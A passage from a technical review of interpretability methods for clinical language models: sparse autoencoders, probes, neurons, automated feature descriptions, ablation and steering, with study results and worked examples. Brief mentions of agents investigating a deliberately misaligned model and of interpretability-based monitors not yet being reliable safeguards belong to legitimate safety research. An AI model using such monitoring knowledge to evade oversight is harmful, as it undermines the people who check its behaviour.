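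Ablating SAE features in the tokens highlighted by label attention lowered the probability of the model's top code by 0.837 on average, while the probabilities of all other codes changed by a total of 2.57. Deleting those tokens' hidden states entirely lowered the top code's probability by 0.834 and changed the others by 2.64, so the SAE was only slightly more precise than deleting whole tokens. Most of the precision came from label attention, since ablating features in every token raised the total change in other codes to 184.

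The team also tested whether SAE features can explain odd highlights in general. They collected 12,891 cases in which label attention had linked a stop word, such as "and" or "the", to a code. For each case, they ablated each feature that was highly active on the word and listed the ten codes this affected most. The original code was on at least one of these lists in 91% of cases with the standard SAE, compared with 37% for an encoder with random directions.

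| Source of the directions | Code recovered from stop word | Odd token found by experts | Odd token found by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 91% | 49% | 46% |
| SPINE, an SAE with a different penalty | 89% | 56% | 44% |
| Single positions of the hidden state | 61% | 45% | 39% |
| Principal components | 53% | 41% | 29% |
| Independent components | 40% | 45% | 37% |
| Random directions | 37% | 44% | 39% |

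The first column overstates the SAEs' advantage. They have 6,144 features, while the other methods have about 768. A feature counted as highly active if it was in the top 3.5% for that word, which allows up to 215 features for an SAE and only 27 for the others. Since every feature contributes ten codes, an SAE can make many more guesses. How much this matters depends on how many SAE features are active on a typical stop word, which Wu and colleagues do not report. The test also counts the model's own link between word and code as the right answer, so a high score shows that the features reflect the model's behaviour, not that the patient had an infected wound.

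A steering test gave a similarly mixed result. Wu and colleagues raised features one at a time to a very high value on a blank input and counted the codes that switched on. SPINE features switched on 3,681 codes, but so did random directions, so the count alone means little. When the team repeated the stop-word test with the codes each feature had switched on, SPINE features recovered 89% of the codes, against 26% for random directions.

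### Whether people can read the features

The last two columns of the table come from a test of readability. A licensed physician and a medical scientist trainee saw five tokens in context, made up of the four that most strongly activated one feature and a random token from elsewhere. If the feature has a clear topic, the random token should be easy to spot. For one feature, the four tokens concerned heart conditions and the random token was "laparoscopic" (relating to keyhole surgery on the abdomen).

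Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time. The experts found it for 49% of the standard SAE's features and 56% of SPINE's, but also for 44% of random directions. If the experts recognise a share *r* of features and guess on the rest, their score is *r* + (1 − *r*)/5. That puts *r* at about 36% for the standard SAE, 45% for SPINE and 30% for random directions. If each percentage rests on 100 judgements, the 12-point gap between SPINE and random directions is about 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.

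Random directions probably do so well because a transformer gives similar words similar hidden states, so the tokens furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A list of related phrases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and a reviewer needs to know how often random directions produce equally coherent lists.

The number of readable features is a better argument for the SAEs. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical language model, took the same test on every feature and identified the intruder for 2,828 features of the standard SAE, compared with 299 random directions. A larger set of readable features can cover more topics, even if its features are only a little easier to read. Label attention, which learns from the codes, did best on this test at 58%.

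The features varied widely in how clear their themes were. One SPINE feature fired only on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, under its various names and abbreviations. Another combined food, fluids, stomach emptying and collapsed lungs. The team links this feature to acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, because steering it made the acidosis code more likely. They found no theme in a third feature.

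Wu and colleagues' reported results come from their second attempt. They first trained the SAEs on both the notes and the padding that fills up short ones. Padding has no bearing on the codes, but it dominated every batch, and many of the resulting features were medically irrelevant. About 500 features accounted for much of the effect on predictions. The team then removed the padding and trained new SAEs. The standard SAE's score on the stop-word test rose from 79% to 91%, but the team had also loosened the cutoff for counting a feature as highly active, which allows more guesses.

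The published word list for the wound-healing feature still comes from the spoiled SAE. The top token on the list is "dehiscence", the reopening of a surgical wound, with an activation of 0.277, and the lowest activation is 0.271. The list includes "and", "wound" and "breakdown", but also "first", "sex", "service", "name" and "summary". Several of these words come from discharge summary headings or de-identification marks. The model may store information about the wound on heading words, as it seems to do on "and", or the feature may respond partly to headings. A reviewer could find out which by checking whether the feature also fires on "sex" and "service" in the notes of patients who had no surgery.

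The eleven codes published for this feature include neighbouring codes to 998.59 for reopened surgical wounds, but not 998.59 itself. Others are for chest wall repair and mediastinitis, an infection inside the chest. The feature may therefore concern chest wounds after heart surgery more than wound healing in general.

### Training on medical text

Most published SAEs for language models learn from general text. O'Neill and colleagues argue that such an SAE spends its limited list on common patterns and has little room for medicine. They trained SAEs on the hidden states of two Gemma 2 models while the models read about 195,000 medical questions and answers. They compared the results with Gemma Scope, a public collection of general SAEs for the same models, using the share of variance explained:

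1 − Var(**x** − **x̂**) / Var(**x**).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. The medical SAEs scored about 15–20% higher than the general ones on medical text, which is unsurprising because they had trained on it.

The published examples from the medical SAE include features for glandular fever (infectious mononucleosis), fractures of the femur and the hair cells of the inner ear. Those from the general SAE include features for the word "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get". The team had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested how well the explanation predicted which texts activate the feature. The examples from both SAEs had F1 scores above 0.9. Because features for ordinary words like "often" also scored this high, a high interpretability score does not show that a feature is medical.

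Even the medical list includes a "lapse feature", which fires on mentions of both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. The two conditions affect unrelated organs, but their names share the letters "lapse".

These results may not carry over to clinical notes. About 183,000 of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, which have no copied progress notes, nursing shorthand or de-identification marks. O'Neill and colleagues also put every example into the same format so that the SAE would not need features for text structure. A reviewer looking for documentation artefacts needs those features, so an SAE for auditing a hospital's model should train on the hospital's notes with their templates left in.

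### Different features from the same data

Training starts from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. Sainsbury and colleagues trained SAEs with three different seeds to see whether the same features would appear each time. Their model is a small transformer with 14.5 million parameters that processes coded events, such as a high troponin result or a prescription for warfarin, rather than notes. They paired features from different runs as closely as possible and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity between the two features' directions was above 0.7.

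At layer 6, near the end of the model, only 21% of features matched across all the runs. At the input layer, 42% matched, probably because many of those features detect a single event code. Sainsbury and colleagues cite 30% for SAEs on large language models and advise readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

A feature that does not recur across runs may still be meaningful. Two runs can divide diabetes into different subtopics, and both divisions may describe the model reasonably well. The threshold of 0.7 is also somewhat arbitrary. But if a reviewer trains only one SAE and reports that the model "has" a feature for sepsis with kidney failure, that finding partly reflects the random seed. Training several SAEs and reporting only the features that recur would be safer, and it takes little time for small models. Wu and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for ten passes through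 their data once they had stored the hidden states.

### Sparse autoencoders, probes and neurons

Critics of SAEs often compare them with probes. A probe is a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a model's hidden states. Sainsbury and colleagues trained classifiers to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care records. They used MIMIC-IV and eICU, a database from 208 hospitals.

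| Input to the classifier | AUROC, MIMIC-IV | AUROC, eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.914 | 0.880 |
| SAE features | 0.836 | 0.871 |
| Counts of each event code | 0.864 | 0.827 |

On MIMIC-IV, the SAE features did worse than event counts. When the classifiers received the complete record of each stay, the SAE features scored 0.997 and the hidden states 0.975, but complete records include events just before death that give away the outcome. An SAE computes its features from the hidden state, so it can make some of the patient information there easier for a simple classifier to use, but it loses some and cannot add any.

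The loss can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online posts, estimated it by replacing the hidden states at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstructions. The model then usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. In the replies, the researcher Leo Gao broadly agreed but argued that the quality of explanations matters too. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind guessed that SAEs could still be a useful tool. Wu and colleagues' coding model lost much less performance, with its F1 score falling from 0.262 to 0.258 with the standard SAE and to 0.260 with SPINE. Assigning codes from the last layer is a much narrower task than predicting text, so the reconstruction needs to preserve less of the hidden state.

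The best argument for SAEs is that they need no labels. A reviewer can train a probe for diabetes or race only after deciding to look for it. An SAE may include a feature for one department's heading, among thousands of others, even if nobody suspected that the heading mattered. Probes are better for checking whether a known property is present, because an SAE may have no feature for it. O'Neill and colleagues mention an SAE with 34 million features that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the language model could name all of them. Similarly, a clinical model may be able to infer race even if its SAE has no race feature.

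Large research groups have moved away from the project that made SAEs popular. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had given up "ambitious reverse-engineering" of networks in favour of solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Work on SAEs continued elsewhere, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new type of SAE from researchers in the company's fellowship programme, who called SAEs "a valuable tool".

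In late 2026, several researchers questioned whether neurons need separating. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the classic examples from image networks were caused by flaws in the networks' design and weak tools, not superposition. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

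Even if every neuron is readable, a reviewer would have to read a great many of them for a single prediction. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share falls with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than probes trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search.

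None of these studies used a clinical model, and they define neurons differently from Wu and colleagues. These studies examine units inside a transformer's layers, while the "single positions" in the table above are positions in the hidden state that the layers pass on. The experts' 45% for those positions therefore doesn't contradict Cammarata. Testing the units inside a clinical-notes model would take fairly little compute, since it requires no SAE.

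Another alternative is to translate hidden states into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it on a test that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a sentence about a patient would need checking just as much as a feature's name.

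On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction similar to Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim for a full understanding of networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that can improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal states into text is proving easier. The team already bases some of its monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A hospital auditing a readmission model has a narrower goal, and an SAE can still help by suggesting features to test.

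## How top-activating examples can mislead

Reviewers usually name a feature by looking for a shared theme in its top-activating examples. If the ten strongest passages all mention chest pain, they conclude that the feature encodes chest pain. They are assuming that weaker activations resemble the strongest ones, that the theme comes from the feature and not from the collection of texts, and that a reader would not find a theme in ten arbitrary passages. Researchers have found that each assumption can fail.

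### Weaker activations can have other causes

In a convolutional network, max pooling passes on each filter's highest-scoring phrase in a text, even if that phrase matches the filter poorly. Jacovi and colleagues call such poor matches accidental and phrases with high scores deliberate. Their networks sorted reviews of films, products and businesses into positive and negative. One filter for negative reviews selected "looking and offers" from a favourable product review. A display of the selected phrases would present those words as a sign of dissatisfaction.

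The team set a threshold for each filter to tell deliberate phrases from accidental ones. They first assigned the filter to the class, positive or negative, for which it had the larger output weight. They then ran the network on many reviews and recorded the filter's pooled score and whether the network predicted that class. For a cutoff *t*,

purity(*t*) = (reviews scoring at least *t* for which the network predicted the filter's class) / (all reviews scoring at least *t*).

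The threshold is the lowest cutoff with a purity of at least 0.75. Suppose a filter in a readmission model scores 2 or more on 100 notes, and the network predicts readmission for 80 of them, so the purity at a cutoff of 2 is 0.80. If lowering the cutoff to 1.5 adds 60 notes with 30 predicted readmissions, the purity falls to 110/160, or 0.69, so the threshold lies between 1.5 and 2.

Setting every score below its filter's threshold to zero removed about 44% of the pooled phrases in the film-review model, and accuracy rose slightly. For one filter, it removed 99.99%. Purity compares a filter with the network's predictions, so the threshold identifies phrases that accompany those predictions, whether or not they are correct.

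Even above the threshold, a filter can respond to several kinds of phrase. Jacovi and colleagues grouped phrases by how much each word contributed to the score. For one filter in the business-review model, 83% of the phrases resembled "was super intriguing", where the last word contributed most. The other 17% resembled "go wrong when", where the first two words contributed most. This second kind also signals a good review, because people write "can't go wrong". A short list of top phrases could easily contain only one kind.

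A list of top-activating examples also can't show which words suppress a feature, because the phrases they suppress score too low to appear on it. To find such words, Jacovi and colleagues looked for low-scoring phrases that differed from a high-scoring one by a single word. One filter scored "is extremely useful" at 9.5 and "is not useful" at 2.86, with "not" contributing −3.4. Negation lowered that filter's score, but the chest-pain filter in Li and colleagues' diagnosis model gave high scores to phrases with "no chest pain".

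SAE features raise similar problems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a feature described as "monetary values and financial information" that also activated at 156 on the marker that opens every text. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert found a feature that fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The expert noticed the gap only when reading the two features side by side.

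### The theme may belong to the texts

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT for *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, random Wikipedia sentences, and novels. For each sentence, the researchers took the final hidden state of the marker at its start, a list of 768 numbers, and treated each position in the list as a neuron.

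Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone who saw the examples from only one of these datasets could have confidently labelled the neuron based on that pattern.

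The team then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

| Ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

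Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With 25 sets, the standard error of the 80% figure is about 8 percentage points, so the results for neurons and random directions are indistinguishable. Both are further above the 14% for random sentences than chance can explain.

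Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each of the four collections occupies its own region of BERT's hidden-state space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Within a region, the sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction tend to share a topic, much like the tokens in Wu and colleagues' odd-token test. Unusual sentences add to the effect. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences most distant from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted after the team removed them.

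Some patterns held across collections. The team checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, 23–30% of word–neuron pairs showed such a trend. In all four collections, frequency rose with activation for 0.8% of pairs and fell for another 0.8%, far more than chance would produce.

The experiment used whole sentences of general text and no SAE. Still, notes from two hospitals differ in templates, abbreviations and patients, so they may well occupy separate regions too. The section on race describes a feature labeled "vehicle repairs" that fires on heart-valve replacement in clinical notes.

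### Readers find themes in random passages

The table also roughly shows how often one reader finds a pattern in random sentences. Both annotators found one in 14% of the random sets, and only one annotator did in another 38%, so an average annotator found a pattern in about a third of the sets. Individual annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. Some of these patterns may be real, since ten random sentences from one collection can share a topic, but none of them is evidence about a neuron.

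A suggested name makes the problem worse. One expert in *DECODE* could not find a concept in a feature's examples and borrowed the name "careful examination of records" from a group of machine-written descriptions. The expert then reread the examples and found several mismatches. The descriptions also influenced the interpretation of another expert, who read them before the examples.

Clinical experience does not remove this difficulty. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four hospital clinicians with at least ten years' experience rated 30 machine-written labels for features of a model that predicts death from measurements over time. They saw each label with its supporting examples, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Their agreement was only fair, with a weighted kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is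 perfect) of 0.11 to 0.47. Some labels named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the data were not enough to distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The ratings measure how plausible a label looks beside its examples, not whether a clinician could use it to predict when the feature fires.

### Descriptions written and tested by language models

An SAE may have far too many features for people to name, so researchers often have a language model describe each feature from its top-activating examples. A second model, or the same one in a separate step, then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature.

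*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used an early test of automated feature descriptions. GPT-4 wrote a description from five of the 20 text fragments that activated a feature most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones. This test cannot detect when a description fits only the feature's strongest activations.

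Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested descriptions on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Their detection test gives a language model the description and asks whether each passage activates the feature. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual formula for the score:

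score = ½ × (active passages recognised / all active passages + inactive passages rejected / all inactive passages).

Guessing yields 0.5. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a fairly typical median of 0.75.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but missed many weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range of activations scored better on average, though some were too broad. Detection scores had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of the descriptions. A low score doesn't prove that a feature is meaningless, because some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output.

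A high score can also mislead. In the *Kronecker Factorization* study, a description that began "Structural elements in discourse" scored 0.84, although it would barely help a reviewer. The test also uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but most features are rarely active. Suppose a description matches 90% of active passages and 10% of inactive ones, for a score of 0.9. If the feature is active in 1% of a hospital's passages, only about 8% of the passages that match the description will activate it.

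*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested feature descriptions on newly generated texts that should have activated the features. Eight features with description scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of the texts generated for them. For three of the eight, the problem may have been the generated texts.

Scores for individual features are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models while varying the texts, the random draw of examples and the model that wrote the descriptions. Even for detection, the most stable of their four measures, stable differences between features accounted for only 18% of the variation in scores across draws in one model and 7% in the other. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected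 by chance. Average scores hardly changed, so a reviewer who looks only at the average would miss the problem.

A good average interpretability score does not show that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger transformers, the features scored about as well as those from trained models. The random models' features tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, so a feature that fires only on the word "diabetes" could arise in a network that has learned nothing about diabetes.

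### Descriptions on unfamiliar medical texts

*Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) tested whether feature descriptions written from one medical collection work on others. Bouchacourt and Brison trained an SAE with 3,072 features, up to 64 of them active at a time, for a system that matches medical questions to passages. The training collection, CURE, contains 244,600 texts from the medical literature. The language model MedGemma described each feature after reading five top-activating passages, five top-activating questions and two passages that left the feature inactive.

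The same model then received a description and a new text and estimated the probability that the feature was active. A feature counted as active if it was among the 20 strongest for that text. The researchers excluded the texts used to write the descriptions and other passages from the same articles. They reused the descriptions unchanged on five collections that the SAE was not trained on, including nutrition research and web pages about biology.

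The correlation between the estimates and the actual activity was 0.44 on CURE and 0.23 to 0.33 on the other collections. The descriptions thus kept some predictive value, but the correlation fell by a quarter to a half. It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from descriptions that fit only CURE and how much from MedGemma's difficulty in judging unfamiliar texts. When Qwen2.5-3B, another small language model, made the estimates, the correlations were 0.36 on CURE and 0.12 to 0.24 elsewhere.

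Descriptions also fit strong activations better than weak ones. On CURE, MedGemma's average estimate was 0.45 when the feature was among the five strongest in the text and 0.21 when it ranked 16th to 20th.

Five medical experts took a similar test with one passage for each of 30 features. Their averaged answers were right for 27 passages, including all 15 inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.90. However, Bouchacourt and Brison drew those features from the 60 with the best automated scores. The result shows that experts can use a good description, but it is weak evidence about a typical feature. None of the collections consisted of hospital notes.

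### A review procedure

These findings suggest a procedure for naming a feature in a clinical model:

1. Set some notes aside for testing, then read passages from the whole activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.
2. Add near misses, which are passages that resemble the active ones but leave the feature inactive. Changing one word is an easy way to look for them.
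3. Sample a second hospital's notes in the same way. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, other texts can rule out a description that fits only one collection.
4. Give a rater the description and a shuffled set of unseen passages, without the activations or the model's predictions.
5. Calculate the detection score, repeat it with fresh passages, and compare it with scores for random directions that have gone through the same steps.

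In an invented example, a readmission model has a feature whose top passages include "home oxygen at night" and "continue home O2". A reviewer labels it "severe lung disease requiring home oxygen". But the feature also activates, more weakly, on "hospital bed delivered to home" and "visiting nurse for dressing changes". It does not activate on "oxygen given in ambulance" or "home medications continued", so neither "oxygen" nor "home" is enough to activate it. The reviewer changes the description to "equipment or nursing care arranged for the patient's home".

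One clinician now judges passages using the first description, and another uses the revised one. The full test has 20 active passages, 10 passages with no activation and 10 near misses, following the mix in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). Five of the active passages come from each quarter of the activation range. For comparison, an easy test uses the 20 passages with the strongest activation and 20 random inactive ones.

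| Description | Test | Active recognised, of 20 | Inactive rejected, of 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung disease, home oxygen | Easy, first hospital | 19 | 20 | 0.975 |
| Lung disease, home oxygen | Full, first hospital | 6 | 19 | 0.625 |
| Equipment or nursing at home | Full, first hospital | 17 | 18 | 0.875 |
| Equipment or nursing at home | Full, second hospital | 13 | 18 | 0.775 |

The first description scores nearly perfectly on the easy test but poorly on the full one. Without the full test, a physician might have approved the feature because severe lung disease often leads to readmission, even though many patients whose notes activate it have healthy lungs.

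The drop from 0.875 to 0.775 at the second hospital could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 0.08. But all seven active passages that the clinician missed contain the template line "Home services: none", so at this hospital the feature also fires for patients who receive no help at home. The reviewer should broaden the description to cover any mention of home services and test it on new passages, because these seven errors were used to revise it.

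## Whether the model uses what it encodes

A feature can be accurately described without affecting any prediction. Suppose the hidden state of a readmission model has only two numbers, one that rises with signs of heart failure and one that rises with mentions of diabetes, and the final layer calculates the risk from the heart-failure number alone. A classifier can still read diabetes from the hidden state, and the diabetes number correlates with the predicted risk because many diabetic patients also have heart failure. But setting that number to zero changes no prediction. Reading a property from the hidden state, or finding that a feature correlates with it, therefore does not show that changing the feature would change the output, which only an intervention can test.

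### What a probe can show

Researchers use probes, the simple classifiers described earlier, to test whether a property is readable from hidden states. A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised more than how the model represents the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. They then calculated

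selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested two probes on parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on random labels, a gap (or selectivity) of 4.5 points. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on random labels. Its selectivity of 26 points makes its result much better evidence that ELMo's hidden states separate nouns from verbs.

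Many studies use a simpler control, shuffling the real labels among the examples. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a yes-or-no task scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels scored at least 99.97%. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so any probe trained on them should score at chance. This control can catch errors such as test examples leaking into the training data, but unlike Hewitt and Liang's task, it does not measure memorisation.

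Neither control detects a probe that relies on something correlated with the property rather than the property itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in probes that predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which left a control probe only the effect of position to learn. The real probes' AUROC was still higher than the control's, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

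In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise urgent cases from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B, and reached an AUROC of 0.982. Physicians had written 132 of the 144 urgent cases, but 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients, so a classifier that recognised only the source of a text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. A control that shuffles labels separately among the physicians' cases and the patients' messages would show how much of the probe's score comes from writing style.

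Even when a probe correctly detects a property, the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recognised the tense of other sentences from one network's hidden states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on pairs with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. When networks trained on the full data started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, a readmission model built on a pretrained language model may encode whether a patient smokes, even if that information never helped it predict readmission.

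### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing a property from BERT's hidden states and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear classifier to read the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. For one direction **u** of length 1, the removal is

**x̃** = **x** − (**x**·**u**)**u**.

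They repeated this until no classifier did noticeably better than always choosing the most common label. Removing anything from a hidden state can do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
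| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT clearly used parts of speech, because removing them harmed its word predictions far more than removing random directions did. It did not use phrase starts at this layer, although a probe could read them with 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues point out that earlier layers may have already used them. The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Word prediction collapsed when they were removed, but this meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random dimensions caused most of the same damage.

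Even if an ablation doesn't change a model's output, the model may still use the property. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions before a probe could no longer detect where phrases start, so removing only one would have left most of the information in place. *Refit the Probe* states in its subtitle that single-direction ablation is not a necessity test. Training a new probe after the ablation shows whether the property is gone. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' ablations of single SAE features in medical coding.

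### The dispute over attention

Attention weights determine how much each word's hidden state contributes to the prediction, but *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) disputes that they can replace such interventions. Its evidence comes from several datasets, including two made from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. In one, a network predicted whether a patient had a diabetes code, and in the other, whether anaemia was acute or chronic. On these notes, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of a small change to that word was only about 0.4 to 0.5. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that produced nearly the same prediction. They often found such weights, but for notes that the network classified as diabetic, changing the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words are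 almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that weights invented separately for each note are not weights that a trained network would produce. They trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words, and one equalled the original's F1 score of 0.775 on diabetes. But the imitators' attention weights were often less informative. A simple model that reads each word without context had an F1 score of 0.753 when guided by the original weights, but 0.503 when guided by weights from an imitator whose attention differed more from the original's. On anaemia, the two sets of weights worked equally well.

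The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, and they distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its output. A reviewer can treat highlighted words as possible reasons for the prediction, then delete them to see whether it changes.

### Adding a property

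Steering adds a multiple of a direction **v** to the hidden state, **x** ← **x** + α**v**, and measures how the output changes. Ablation and steering can give different results. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the larger group. Erasing the associated information lowered the model's accuracy on the questions by 3.6 percentage points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. But none of 29 versions of steering improved the answers. According to Liu, the direction overlaps heavily with whatever separates right from wrong answers in general, so steering along it also disturbs other computations.

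Basu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 45% of urgent cases in its written responses, or 73% when they used a better method for interpreting the responses. They describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions, but they calculated this by subtracting a sensitivity of 45% from an AUROC of 98%, which are different measures.

Their steering results are more informative. Fixing the 20 SAE features most associated with urgent cases at high values corrected none of the 79 missed cases. Part of the reason may be that an average of 1,455 SAE features were active on each token, so 20 may have been too few to matter. Steering along the difference between detected and missed cases worked somewhat better. At the highest strength, it corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. At a tenth of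 that strength, it corrected five cases and caused five new misses. A random direction corrected seven and caused seven, so the five corrections are not evidence that steering helped at the lower strength.

### Disease chapters in eleven open models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) combined probes, SAE features and steering to study 11 open models, five Qwen and six Gemma, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and looked for a direction for each of 17 ICD chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They labeled each note with the chapter of its main billing code, which is an imperfect record of the patient's illness. They used half of the notes to find the directions and choose all settings, and reported results on the other half, with no patient in both.

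To build a direction, they averaged each note's hidden states over all its tokens and ran the average through an SAE. Let *d*ᵢ be the mean activation of feature *i* in notes from one chapter minus its mean in all other notes. With **h**ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*, as before, the chapter's direction is

**v** = *d*₁**h**₁ + *d*₂**h**₂ + … + *d*ₘ**h**ₘ.

If a heart-failure feature averages 3 in circulatory notes and 0.5 in other notes, its weight is the difference, 2.5. Subtracting the averages removes template headings that are equally common in all chapters, but not headings that only cardiologists use, so the direction can mix a disease with the habits of the department that treats it.

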